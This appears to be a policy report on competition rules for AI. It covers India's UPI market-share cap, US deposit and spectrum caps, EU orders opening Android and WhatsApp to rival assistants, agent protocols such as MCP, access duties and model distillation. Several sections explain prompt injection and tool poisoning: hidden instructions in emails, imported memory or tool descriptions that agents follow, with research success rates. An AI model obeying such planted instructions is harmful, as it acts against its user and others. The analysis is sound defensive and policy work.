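| Users | WhatsApp's payment service in India, until December 2024 | The operator allows growth in stages |
| Assets | The US bank Wells Fargo, 2018 to 2025 | The bank stops growing |
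| Deposits | One bank's share of US deposits | Regulators refuse mergers |
| A scarce input | One company's radio spectrum in a US market, 1994 to 2003 | Regulators refuse licences or require a sale |

Refusing a merger is the mildest way to enforce a cap on market share, because large mergers usually need a regulator's approval anyway and no customer loses a service. A forced sale is harsher and works only if the company can be split. A bank can sell a branch along with its deposits, but nobody can cut a trained AI model into two working halves. A court could order the company to give a rival a copy, but then two developers would have the same model with the same flaws.

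### India's 30 percent limit

In November 2020 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the instant payment system UPI, announced that no outside company's app could handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments. *Protecting UPI, a jewel among Indian fintech innovations*, from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, attributes the rule to a fear that a few platforms would dominate early through network effects and first-mover advantage. Inc42, an Indian start-up news site, also describes a concern about stability, since outages at a few big apps might halt the whole system.

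NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) defines an app's share as the successful payments its users send, divided by all successful UPI payments, over the previous three months. Payments count only toward the sender's app, so a company can sign up any number of shopkeepers to receive money without those payments adding to its share. Deccan Chronicle reports that banks' own apps are exempt. Banks own NPCI, so its owners are exempt from a limit that applies to their competitors, although NPCI reserved the right to extend the cap to others later.

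Apps that were already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. In December 2022 NPCI gave them two more years. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) justified the delay by citing the potential of digital payments and the need for other banks and companies to reach more customers. On 31 December 2024 NPCI extended the deadline again, to 31 December 2026.

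A third postponement is likely. *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (Business Standard, 30 November 2026) cites people aware of the matter who expect another extension, probably a shorter one, but say NPCI has not decided. One of them said the decision would have been easier if merchants had started paying a fee on UPI payments, because small apps could have spent the income on attracting customers.

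The two leading apps have lost ground in the meantime, though both are still over the limit:

| Share of UPI payments | October 2024 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 32.7% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Concentration index (HHI) | at least 3,670 | about 3,290 | about 3,150 |

The May index uses the ten largest apps' shares from *Top 10 UPI Apps in India by Market Share in 2026* (2026), published by the exam-preparation site Adda247, which attributes them to NPCI. The October 2026 figure assumes that the smaller apps have since grown in proportion.

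If NPCI enforced the cap, 17 percent of all payments would have to move to other apps. The index would then depend on where they went:

| October 2026 | HHI | Equal-sized apps giving the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shares | about 3,150 | 3.2 |
| Both leaders at 30%, the excess to Paytm, the third-largest app | about 2,480 | 4.0 |
| Both leaders at 30%, the excess to all other apps in proportion | about 2,090 | 4.8 |
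| Both leaders at 30%, the excess to many tiny apps | about 1,900 | 5.3 |

Two apps at exactly 30 percent contribute 900 + 900 = 1,800 to the index by themselves. Even a perfectly enforced cap would therefore leave UPI in the range that American agencies call highly concentrated.

IANS's *UPI transactions surge 16 pc to Rs 31.53 lakh crore in October* (2026) gives a total of 25.47 billion payments for the month, so the leaders handled about 4.3 billion more than the cap allows, or roughly twice Paytm's entire volume. PhonePe would have to lose a third of its payments to meet the cap.

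### Why enforcement means turning people away

An app can't easily lower its share without refusing payments or customers. Its users decide how often they pay, and its share also depends on how much people use other apps. Declining payments above the limit would leave shoppers unable to pay at the till, so NPCI chose to stop apps over the limit from taking new customers.

Under the procedure, NPCI warns an app when its market share reaches 25 percent and again just above 27 percent. Above 30 percent, the app must stop accepting new customers, though an existing customer who changes phones doesn't count as new. NPCI can grant an extendable exemption of up to six months, during which the app may accept at most half of its sign-up requests. If the app doesn't comply, NPCI can fine it or block its new users centrally. NPCI also drafted an apology for people an app turns away, telling them to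 wait until the app's market share goes down.

Closing an app to newcomers lowers its share slowly. UPI payments grew by 23 percent in the year to October 2026. If PhonePe took no new customers and its existing ones paid exactly as often as before, its share would reach 30 percent once the total had grown by

45.1 / 30 − 1 ≈ 50 percent

which would take about two years. If existing customers made 10 percent more payments each year, it would take more than three and a half. Google Pay, which is only slightly over the limit, would need less than four months if its customers' payments stayed constant.

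Many of the people turned away would be new to digital payments. Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, told a Business Standard conference that UPI had 450 million users and that 600 million more were still to join. Anyone turned away could use another app to pay the same shops, so the harm to each person would be small. But UPI is meant to bring new users in, and being refused would be a poor first experience of it.

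Outlook Startup compares the cap to asking a company to turn away a willing, paying customer. A 2022 editorial in Business Standard argued that it makes no sense to penalise a company for winning customers, and that the Competition Commission of India should deal with any abuse of market power. These objections are reasonable when the concern is prices, since UPI apps can't charge for payments, but they are weaker when the concern is outages.

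PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari calls the systemic risk from outages "a solved engineering problem" because users can substitute one UPI app for another. That is true for users who have already set up a second app. If PhonePe, with its current 45.1 percent share, failed and all its users switched, the remaining apps would face 1/(1 − 0.451) ≈ 1.8 times their normal traffic. If PhonePe's share were 30 percent, they would face about 1.4 times. The cap would make a big app's outage easier to absorb, but it would not help if NPCI's central system failed, because every app uses it.

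### What reduced the leaders' share

PhonePe and Google Pay's combined share rose from 80 percent in 2021 to 86 percent in May 2024, according to Outlook Business (2026). The cap had been announced throughout that period, so the announcement alone evidently didn't stop their share from growing. Their share then fell to 77 percent by October 2026, although the cap was still not enforced.

New competitors account for much of the fall. Two of them, Navi and super.money, took about 5.5 percent of payments within two years of launching. Adda247 credits Navi's growth mainly to cashback offers and its links with other financial services. NPCI also helped by approving 20 new app companies in 2024 and investing in its own app, BHIM, which grew fivefold in two years but only to about 1 percent of payments. It plans to let smaller apps offer some features before the leaders can. The cap may have contributed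 by discouraging the leaders from spending on promotions, but no study separates that effect from that of the newcomers' cashback.

NPCI did enforce a limit on WhatsApp, whose payment service could expand only in stages until NPCI lifted the restriction at the end of 2024. WhatsApp had a huge number of messaging users but few payment customers, so the limit inconvenienced few people. Its share of payments was 0.65 percent in May 2026. Regulators seem to find it easier to restrain a newcomer than to shrink a leader, but a measure against concentration should mainly restrain leaders. If a government wants to cap AI usage, it would do better to set the cap before any company exceeds it.

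### The American limit on bank deposits

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let American banks expand across state lines. To keep deposits from concentrating in a few national banks, Congress barred a bank from buying one in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the rule to purchases of savings institutions. It also barred mergers that would give one company more than 10 percent of the financial industry's liabilities. These changes were meant to protect financial stability as much as competition.

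A bank can still pass 10 percent by attracting customers, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both done so. The law made it very hard for the largest banks to buy one another, but most mergers were far too small for the cap to matter. The number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 12,600 in 1994 to about 4,500 thirty years later.

The law also makes an exception for failing banks. In May 2023 JPMorgan, already above the limit, bought most of First Republic on the day regulators closed it. Regulators wanted a quick, secure sale, and a very large bank was well placed to complete one. A government might likewise have to decide whether to waive a cap if an AI company collapsed and only the market leader had the staff and computers to keep the failed company's systems running.

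The deposit limit is still in force after more than thirty years, probably because it has never required a bank to refuse a depositor. Its success is easy to overstate because it doesn't restrict growth from new customers, the kind of growth India's cap is meant to stop.

### The American limit on radio spectrum

Mobile companies need radio spectrum, and the FCC decides who may use it. In 1994, before auctioning new mobile licences, the FCC barred any company from holding more than 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile telephony in one area. It wanted to stop established companies from buying all the new licences. The cap left room for at least four companies in each area. Enforcement was simple because every licence transfer needed the FCC's approval.

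Six companies built national networks. By the FCC's figures, companies' revenue per minute of calls fell by about three quarters between 1994 and 2002. The cap accounts for only part of the drop, because the new licences and the move to digital equipment would have lowered prices anyway.

In 2001 the FCC raised its spectrum cap to 55 megahertz, which it already allowed in rural areas, and decided to abolish the cap from January 2003. It thought competition was strong enough that it could review deals one at a time, and mobile companies said they needed more spectrum for new services. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which left four national companies. T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three. Case-by-case review still had some effect. The FCC and the Justice Department opposed AT&T's plan to buy T-Mobile, which led AT&T to drop it in 2011.

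A cap fixed in megahertz would have needed frequent revision anyway, because the FCC kept releasing more spectrum. A fixed cap on AI computing power would go out of date much faster, because chip companies add to the supply every quarter and no government allocates chips by licence.

### Proposals to limit concentration in AI

Most proposals for regulating AI concern ownership and conduct, and few set a percentage cap on market share. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for regulating AI as a network industry, including by separating its layers. A separation rule could stop a cloud company from owning a model developer that competes with its cloud customers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) list price regulation, public options and democratic governance requirements among the remedies proposed by supporters of this approach, and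 oppose adopting them now.

Governments have intervened most strongly in mergers. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the chip designer Nvidia from buying Arm, whose designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. Partial ownership has proved harder to limit. In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a case over Google's search monopoly, asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for notice of future investments.

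Two proposals to limit computing power had different aims. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ calculations for training any one model. This would limit capability, but a hundred companies could each train a model just below the ceiling. To control where advanced chips went, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that would have stopped large American cloud companies from placing more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. The department withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

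A share cap on AI use would be harder to administer than India's cap. NPCI's central system processes most UPI payments, and companies have to report the rest every month. Each AI company processes its own requests, so a regulator would depend on company reports. It would also have to decide whether a one-line question counts the same as a day's work by an agent.

UPI apps all follow the same payment rules, so someone PhonePe turns away is about as well protected with Paytm. AI companies set their own safeguards, so a cap would push new users towards riskier assistants if the most popular one were the safest, and towards safer ones if it were the least safe.

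Regulators and researchers have judged the Indian and American caps by their effects on prices, the entry of new companies and stability. None measured whether a cap made accidents more or less common. The case closest to safety is Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls, and lifted the limit in June 2025. In the same way, a regulator could stop an AI developer from adding computing power until it fixed a failing safety programme. This would give the developer a commercial reason to fix it, which a fixed percentage cap doesn't provide.

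### Whether market power pays for research

Goldstein and Salib dispute Vipra and Korinek's natural-monopoly argument. Training the best model is very expensive, they say, but matching it six months later is cheap because methods keep improving. They also argue that user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models mainly by training them in virtual environments on hard problems with checkable answers, so having more users doesn't automatically put a company ahead.

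If cheap imitators already restrain the leaders' prices, a cap on market share would do little to lower them. Imitation is also a safety concern, because a dangerous capability that only three companies have today could be within reach of many more in six months, with or without a cap.

They add that some market power is useful because it rewards innovation, as a patent does. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and each percentage point of market share is worth $250 million over the model's life. A developer that expects to win 45 percent of the market expects to earn $11.25 billion and goes ahead. Under a 30 percent cap it can earn at most $7.5 billion, so it doesn't build the model.

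That would hurt customers, but it could improve safety. In Gan's model of the AI race, a smaller prize for winning slows every developer and makes a catastrophe less likely. A cap on usage would also move some of the leader's customers to its rivals, which reduces the reward for winning. But those customers might keep more developers in the race, and a leader short of money might cut safety research first.

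A government that came to rely on income from AI would also have a reason to oppose a cap on market share. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become to fund a payment to the public worth 11 percent of US GDP. If the government captured about 15 percent of the income from AI, automated tasks would need to become about 5.6 times as productive as before AI. At 33 percent, the figure falls to 3.2. Market concentration lowers the requirement further by raising profits, though Nayebi describes this as a fiscal result and does not endorse monopoly.

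### Whether rules on joint ownership would help

*Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on the competition law blog Truth on the Market, argues against restricting partnerships, minority investments and cloud agreements before there is evidence of harm, because such deals help younger companies get the money and computing power they need to compete. It also warns that keeping large technology companies out could remove an important check on today's AI leaders. The chatbot figures offer some support for this warning, since Google's Gemini gained the most as ChatGPT's share of visits fell.

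Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models, so they mostly set aside the question of companies owning several layers of AI infrastructure. They do give an example in favour of such ownership, since Google's own AI chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly. Supporters of separation can reply that such ownership makes backups less independent, but keeping critical services on separate infrastructure would address that risk more directly than breaking up the companies.

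### Foreign rivals

Another objection is that a national cap restrains domestic companies while foreign ones continue to grow. The strength of this objection depends on what the cap limits. A limit on sales within a country applies to foreign companies too. India's cap, for example, falls mainly on two American-owned apps, one of them Walmart's PhonePe. A limit on research or computing power reaches only companies that a government can inspect, so a foreign developer outside its reach could catch up or take the lead.

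A usage cap carries a larger risk for a country than blocking a merger, which leaves both companies with the staff and computers they already had. Some people turned away by a domestic assistant might switch to running a foreign open-weight model on their own machines, where no regulator could count their requests or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

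## Interoperability and access rules applied to AI

India's cap on payment apps tries to hold the leaders down directly. Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave them, which could slow AI developers if it reduces first-mover advantage. In AI, though, the word *interoperability* covers four different things:

| | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | A person moves conversations and saved preferences from one assistant to another | A general right in European data protection law |
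| Device access | A rival's assistant uses the functions of a phone or a messaging service | European regulators ordered it in two cases in 2026 |
| Agent protocols | An AI agent uses other companies' tools, or deals with their agents, in a shared format | Companies adopted them voluntarily |
| Access duty | Any customer can buy the use of a company's model | A proposal |

A person who uses data portability rules to move to an insecure AI assistant mainly puts their own data at risk, whereas an access rule that forces a company to sell a dangerous model to a criminal puts strangers at risk.

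### Moving to another assistant

Data portability is meant to make it easier to leave an assistant that has learned its user's habits. People in the European Union can already request a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company and pass it to a rival. Regulators' guidance on this right includes data the company has observed, such as usage records, but excludes conclusions the company has drawn. Users can therefore take their conversations to a new assistant, but may have no right to the profile the old one compiled from those conversations. This exclusion matters less than it would for older products, because the new assistant can read the conversations and compile its own profile.

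Someone who breaks into an account can use its export function to download years of private conversations in one file. A company can reduce this risk by notifying the user and waiting a day before it releases the file. When a user switches assistants, the imported memory may also contain an instruction that an attacker planted in the old assistant. The new assistant's developer has to make sure that it treats imported text as information and never as a command.

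Businesses that build software on AI models can switch suppliers more easily. Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code. The business still has to test its product again because the models behave differently. The shared format does not create a link through which an attack could spread between suppliers, because each customer still deals with each supplier separately.

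Portability does little to reduce the advantage of an assistant that comes with the phone and can do things on it that rival assistants can't. European regulators have concentrated on that advantage.

### Android's functions for rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that puts extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls *gatekeepers*. As a gatekeeper, Google must give other developers free access to the Android features that its own services use. Google's assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken wake phrase, take account of what is on the screen and carry out tasks inside other apps. Assistants that users install themselves mostly can't, according to the European Commission's Q&A *Alphabet specification proceedings*. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Android phones.

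The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. Google must open 11 features, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | What a rival's assistant could do, with the user's consent |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Respond to its own spoken phrase or to a long press of the home button |
| Understanding the situation | Use data that apps keep on the phone, the screen, the microphone, the camera and the location |
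| Acting | Send a message, change a setting, or operate another app step by step in a separate window |
| Running | Use the AI models already on the phone, install its own, and work in the background |

Google has until 1 August 2027 to meet most of these requirements, and a year longer to let several assistants listen for their activation phrases at once. If it improves one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals the improvement at the same time.

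Google warned that giving outside apps deep system-level permissions would bypass protections built into the hardware and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). It has since appealed to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

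A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can follow an instruction in a malicious email as if it came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. An assistant that only summarises the email may produce a bad summary, but one that can also operate a banking app may send money.

Gemini has this weakness too, so the added risk depends on how much worse the rivals are. Suppose Gemini obeys 1 in 10,000 malicious messages, rival assistants obey 3 in 10,000, and a fifth of users switch to a rival. The average would rise from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 per 10,000. If a security check kept out every rival that obeyed more than 1.5 per 10,000, the average would be at most 1.1. If the rivals were safer than Gemini, the average would fall below 1. Google assumes in its warning that the rivals are worse, but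 nobody has published figures that would show whether they are.

The Commission did allow for such a check on five of the features, including the ones for operating apps and reading their stored data. For these, Google may require rivals to meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent bodies will certify rivals from May 2027 and must decide on each application within four weeks. But a company can replace the model behind its assistant at any time, so a certified model may be out of use two months later. The five features don't include the live feeds from the microphone, camera and screen, although these seem at least as sensitive as the ability to change a phone's settings. The protection for those feeds is the same user consent that applies to Google.

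*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, criticises the arrangement because it puts Google in charge of certifying its competitors. Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant on evidence of serious harm to users, although the Commission didn't define how strong the evidence must be. Some conditions are hard to test, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission also dropped a draft requirement that Google routinely supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, so rivals will find it harder to spot delays and complain.

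The same post finds the decision inconsistent with an earlier one about Apple's iPhones. In that decision, the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access, and that the law allows restrictions only to protect the integrity of the system, not for cybersecurity in general. The post suggests that the Commission may regard AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case. This would be a sensible distinction, since agents can do things that headphones can't, such as reading a bank statement or ordering groceries.

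Google could reduce suspicion by putting Gemini through the same certification. If Gemini failed a condition, the condition would be either too strict for everyone or a reason to restrict Gemini.

A gatekeeper can also avoid opening a feature by not offering it. On 8 June 2026, Apple blamed the DMA for the delay of a new AI version of Siri in the EU, and the Commission rejected the accusation the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Withholding a feature removes its security risks as well as its benefits, so an interoperability mandate could make phones safer by leading companies to withhold features, which the mandate's supporters do not want.

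### Search data for chatbots

On the same day as the Android decision, the Commission told Google to share search data with rival search engines from January 2027. AI chatbots that search the web also qualify for the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must anonymise the data first and may charge a price set by a formula. Before sharing, it may assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks.

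Google says the safeguards are inadequate and that users have not known about the sharing or agreed to it. In an earlier case, in 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of their names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. The Commission requires several layers of anonymisation, much more than AOL used, and the data goes to vetted companies rather than the public. But a mistake could not be undone for the people in the data, whereas Google could switch off a rival assistant's access to Android within hours.

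### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case concerns access that a company had already given. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface provided by its owner, Meta, and AI companies used it to offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 15 January 2026 it would ban general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February. It also reports that Meta readmitted the rivals on 4 March for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban.

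On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends. The order expires in June 2029 at the latest, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). The Commission rarely issues such temporary orders and had last done so in 2019. Italy's competition authority had already taken similar steps against Meta, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes.

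Meta mainly cited technical strain rather than security. A WhatsApp spokesperson said chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Meta later complained that OpenAI and other large companies would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press). The Commission rejected the argument about technical pressures in its full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed in August 2026, its lawyers at Slaughter and May report.

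A company whose systems are under strain could reasonably charge for the cost of carrying the messages. Ribera said that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no figures. A fee could amount to a ban. If it were 5 cents per reply, for example, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's maker about €30 a month, more than most people pay for an AI subscription.

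The safety risk in this case is small. A chatbot on WhatsApp, like any other business contact, receives the messages people send it but can't read their other conversations or operate their phones. Opening the service to rivals gives them customers but little power over those customers' devices.

The case may still discourage AI companies from opening their services. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a law firm's commentary, explains that competition law makes it easier to act against a dominant company that withdraws access than against one that never gave it. A company that refuses from the start usually breaks the law only if rivals can't do without access. The order may also be overturned on appeal. In 2001 the Commission imposed similar measures on the data company IMS Health, and the court suspended them within months.

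### A security reason or a pretext

A dominant company has a commercial reason to say that openness is dangerous, and it usually knows more about its system than the regulator does. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025) proposes a way to examine such claims. The researchers found 14 cases in the EU's competition database in which authorities had required digital products to interoperate, then studied six kinds of technology in detail, from messaging to contactless payment.

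Landis and colleagues sort the companies' objections into three types, because each type needs different evidence. An *engineering* concern arises when two systems have never connected and someone has to build the link without losing existing protections. For example, WhatsApp and a rival messaging service would need a way to exchange messages that neither company can read. Technical evidence can sometimes settle such a dispute. A *vetting* concern arises when outside products can already connect but the company doubts that they are safe, as with app stores. Technical evidence alone can't settle this, because only a phone that installs no software would be completely protected, and every company accepts some risk in exchange for usefulness. Personal computers run almost anything, while games consoles run only what their makers approve. The researchers attribute this difference to business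 choices rather than to any fundamental difference in security.

A *hybrid* concern combines the two. The company has reserved a feature for its own product, so it has to build access for outsiders as well as check them. Landis and colleagues consider this the most difficult type because rivals need the company's engineering help, and the company also decides whether to let them in. Android's assistant features fit this description well.

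They then ask four questions about each case, which give these answers for the two European disputes over assistants:

| Question | Android | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Does opening up conflict with the company's commercial interests? | Yes, Gemini would lose exclusive features | Yes, Meta AI would no longer be the only assistant |
| Does the company's objection serve those interests? | Yes | Yes |
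| What would the company have to change? | Build access to features it designed for Gemini, and check who uses them | Go back to the terms it offered before October 2025 |
| How did security conflict with other goals before, and how would it afterwards? | Gemini already reads screens and operates apps, and rivals would add more such agents | Businesses already ran automated accounts over the same connection, and chatbots would again be among them |

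Google's objection serves its own interests but is partly true, since Google would have to build something new and an insecure rival could do real damage. Meta's is weaker because the connection had worked under the old terms, which Meta itself ended. Landis and colleagues warn regulators not to accept security as a pretext or underestimate how hard it is to build secure links between systems.

The objections seem to depend heavily on circumstances. Landis and colleagues observe that companies that agreed to interoperability commitments to get a merger approved said almost nothing about them in public, let alone that they would endanger users. The only exception was Google's purchase of the fitness-device company Fitbit. A company that wants a merger has no reason to alarm regulators or its own customers. Landis and colleagues caution that companies may have raised security arguments with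 the Commission in private.

### Protocols for agents

Companies have connected AI agents to other software mostly without being legally required to. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for these connections. A program that contains an AI model requests a list of available tools from a connector, called an MCP server. The list describes each tool, such as "search the customer records" or "send an email", in ordinary language. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the program sends the request and gives the model the result. Without a shared format, connecting 10 assistants to 1,000 services would take 10,000 separate links, one for each pair. With one, it takes only 1,010, one for each assistant and each service.

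OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within months, even though a rival, Anthropic, had designed it. Telephone networks of similar size often connect voluntarily in much the same way. Google designed a second protocol, Agent2Agent, for communication between agents from different companies, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

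These foundations maintain the text of the protocols but don't decide who may connect. Unlike Pix, MCP has no membership to revoke, and its specification makes checks on a user's authority optional. An agent that trusts every connector would repeat the error made in the telephone signalling system, which trusted every network connected to it.

The model reads each tool's description, so whoever writes the description can hide an instruction in it that can take effect even if the model never uses the tool. Researchers call this *tool poisoning*. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 AI agents on more than 1,300 such cases built around 45 real connectors. The most vulnerable agent, which used OpenAI's o1-mini, followed the hidden instruction 73 percent of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. The model that refused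 most often did so in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

Those models are old, and developers have trained later ones to resist planted instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a single planted instruction worked on Claude Opus 4.5 about 5 percent of the time in one set of tests. When the attackers had ten attempts, at least one worked about a third of the time. An attacker on the internet can usually try more than ten times, so a better model reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

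Surveys of the connectors themselves found many weaknesses:

- Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 publicly available servers. About 7 percent had ordinary security flaws, and about 5.5 percent showed signs of tool poisoning.
- The security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 servers in 2025. Just over half relied on long-lived passwords or keys that a thief could reuse, and fewer than a tenth used the more modern method that limits what each login can do.
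- Another security company, BlueRock, reported in January 2026 that more than a third of some 7,000 servers had a potential flaw that could let outsiders reach private systems behind them.

If 5.5 percent of servers were poisoned and a user connected to ten at random, the chance that at least one was poisoned would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43 percent. The true figure is probably much lower because users choose well-known servers, many of the scanned servers are hobby projects that few people use, and scanners produce false alarms.

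A connector can be safe when a user installs it and become harmful later. In September 2025, researchers found that a popular unofficial connector for sending email had begun secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. Its first fifteen versions were harmless, so it would have passed a check at installation. Similarly, thieves used approved logins to get into Brazil's payment system.

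AI companies have responded with directories of approved connectors. These help, but they give the directory's owner the same discretion that Google has over assistants on Android. A company could leave out a connector because it is unsafe or because it competes with the company's own product, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. An independent body that checked connectors and published its reasons for each refusal could serve several directories and would have less incentive to exclude competitors.

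### A duty to serve everyone

Telephone companies in many countries have to serve anyone who pays, a duty called *common carriage*. Narechania and Sitaraman, the law professors who want to separate the layers of the AI industry, have also proposed rules against discrimination between customers. These rules would stop a model's supplier from refusing to serve companies that compete with its own products. They would also address Vipra and Korinek's concern that a supplier can cut off any business built on its model.

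A strict access rule would have made Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview unlawful. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave access only to organisations selected for a programme called Project Glasswing, which were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that redirect some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

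The interval of about two months can matter a good deal. Suppose a new model makes 1,000 flaws in common software easy to exploit, and maintainers can repair 100 a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the flaws stay open for five weeks on average, or 5,000 flaw-weeks in all. If maintainers get it eight weeks early, only 200 flaws remain at release, and they stay open for one week on average, or 200 flaw-weeks in all. The real gain would be smaller because users don't install repairs at once.

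It is uncertain how much Mythos Preview helped defenders. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need to find flaws. Better exploitation helps them decide which repairs are urgent, but it helps attackers more directly.

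Restricted release creates problems that a duty to serve would avoid. A private company decides who gets access, and a small hospital or foreign government left off its list faces the same attackers without the same tool. Anthropic's motive is less suspect than Google's or Meta's because it gave up sales by holding the model back, although a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell can also attract investors.

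Lawmakers could write a duty that allows for such cases by letting a company restrict a model if it publishes objective conditions and applies them to everyone, as Google must for Android's five sensitive features. A bank and a hospital could then qualify for early access on the same terms. But if the conditions are precise enough to prevent favouritism, attackers can also learn from them what they have to fake. A company would also need to be able to refuse a customer at short notice on suspicion alone, and it couldn't always prove its suspicion without revealing how it detects misuse.

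### Copying a model through its outputs

Wider access also makes it easier to copy a model by distillation, because a developer can train a new model on answers collected through ordinary paid access. Distillation is common and legal in itself, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in July talks, before the advisory, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason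 Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their positions, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one protects the companies' reputation for original work.

Companies already find distillation hard to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy software team can exceed in a day, so a per-customer usage limit would not have caught them. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts and then close the fraudulent ones.

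An access duty would weaken that defence. A company could no longer refuse service because a customer comes from a particular country or builds competing models, and a ban on distillation might count as discrimination against rivals. The companies in Anthropic's complaint got access without such a duty, so copying is already possible, but the duty would make it cheaper and less risky for the copier.

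Whether copying a model by training on its answers is bad for safety depends on what the copier does. A copier can leave the refusals out of its training data, so the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. The harm would be permanent if the copier released the copy as an open-weight model. But easy copying also reduces the reward for being first, which slows developers down in Gan's race model. A developer that expects others to copy a model within months may, however, keep its best one private, where outside researchers can't examine it.

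### Easier switching and added risk

Data portability and common request formats mainly make it easier for customers to switch providers. They don't connect the companies to each other, and the people who switch bear most of the risk. They have a limited effect on competition, because customers who can leave freely may still prefer the assistant that comes with their phone.

Device access addresses that preference but adds some risk, which varies widely by feature. Letting a rival assistant respond to its own spoken phrase makes it much more visible but gives it little power. The danger is greater if it can operate every app on the phone, because that puts both its user and the people whose messages it reads at risk. A regulator could open the low-risk features first and wait for test results before opening the rest. The Commission, however, has set the same deadline for nearly all 11 features.

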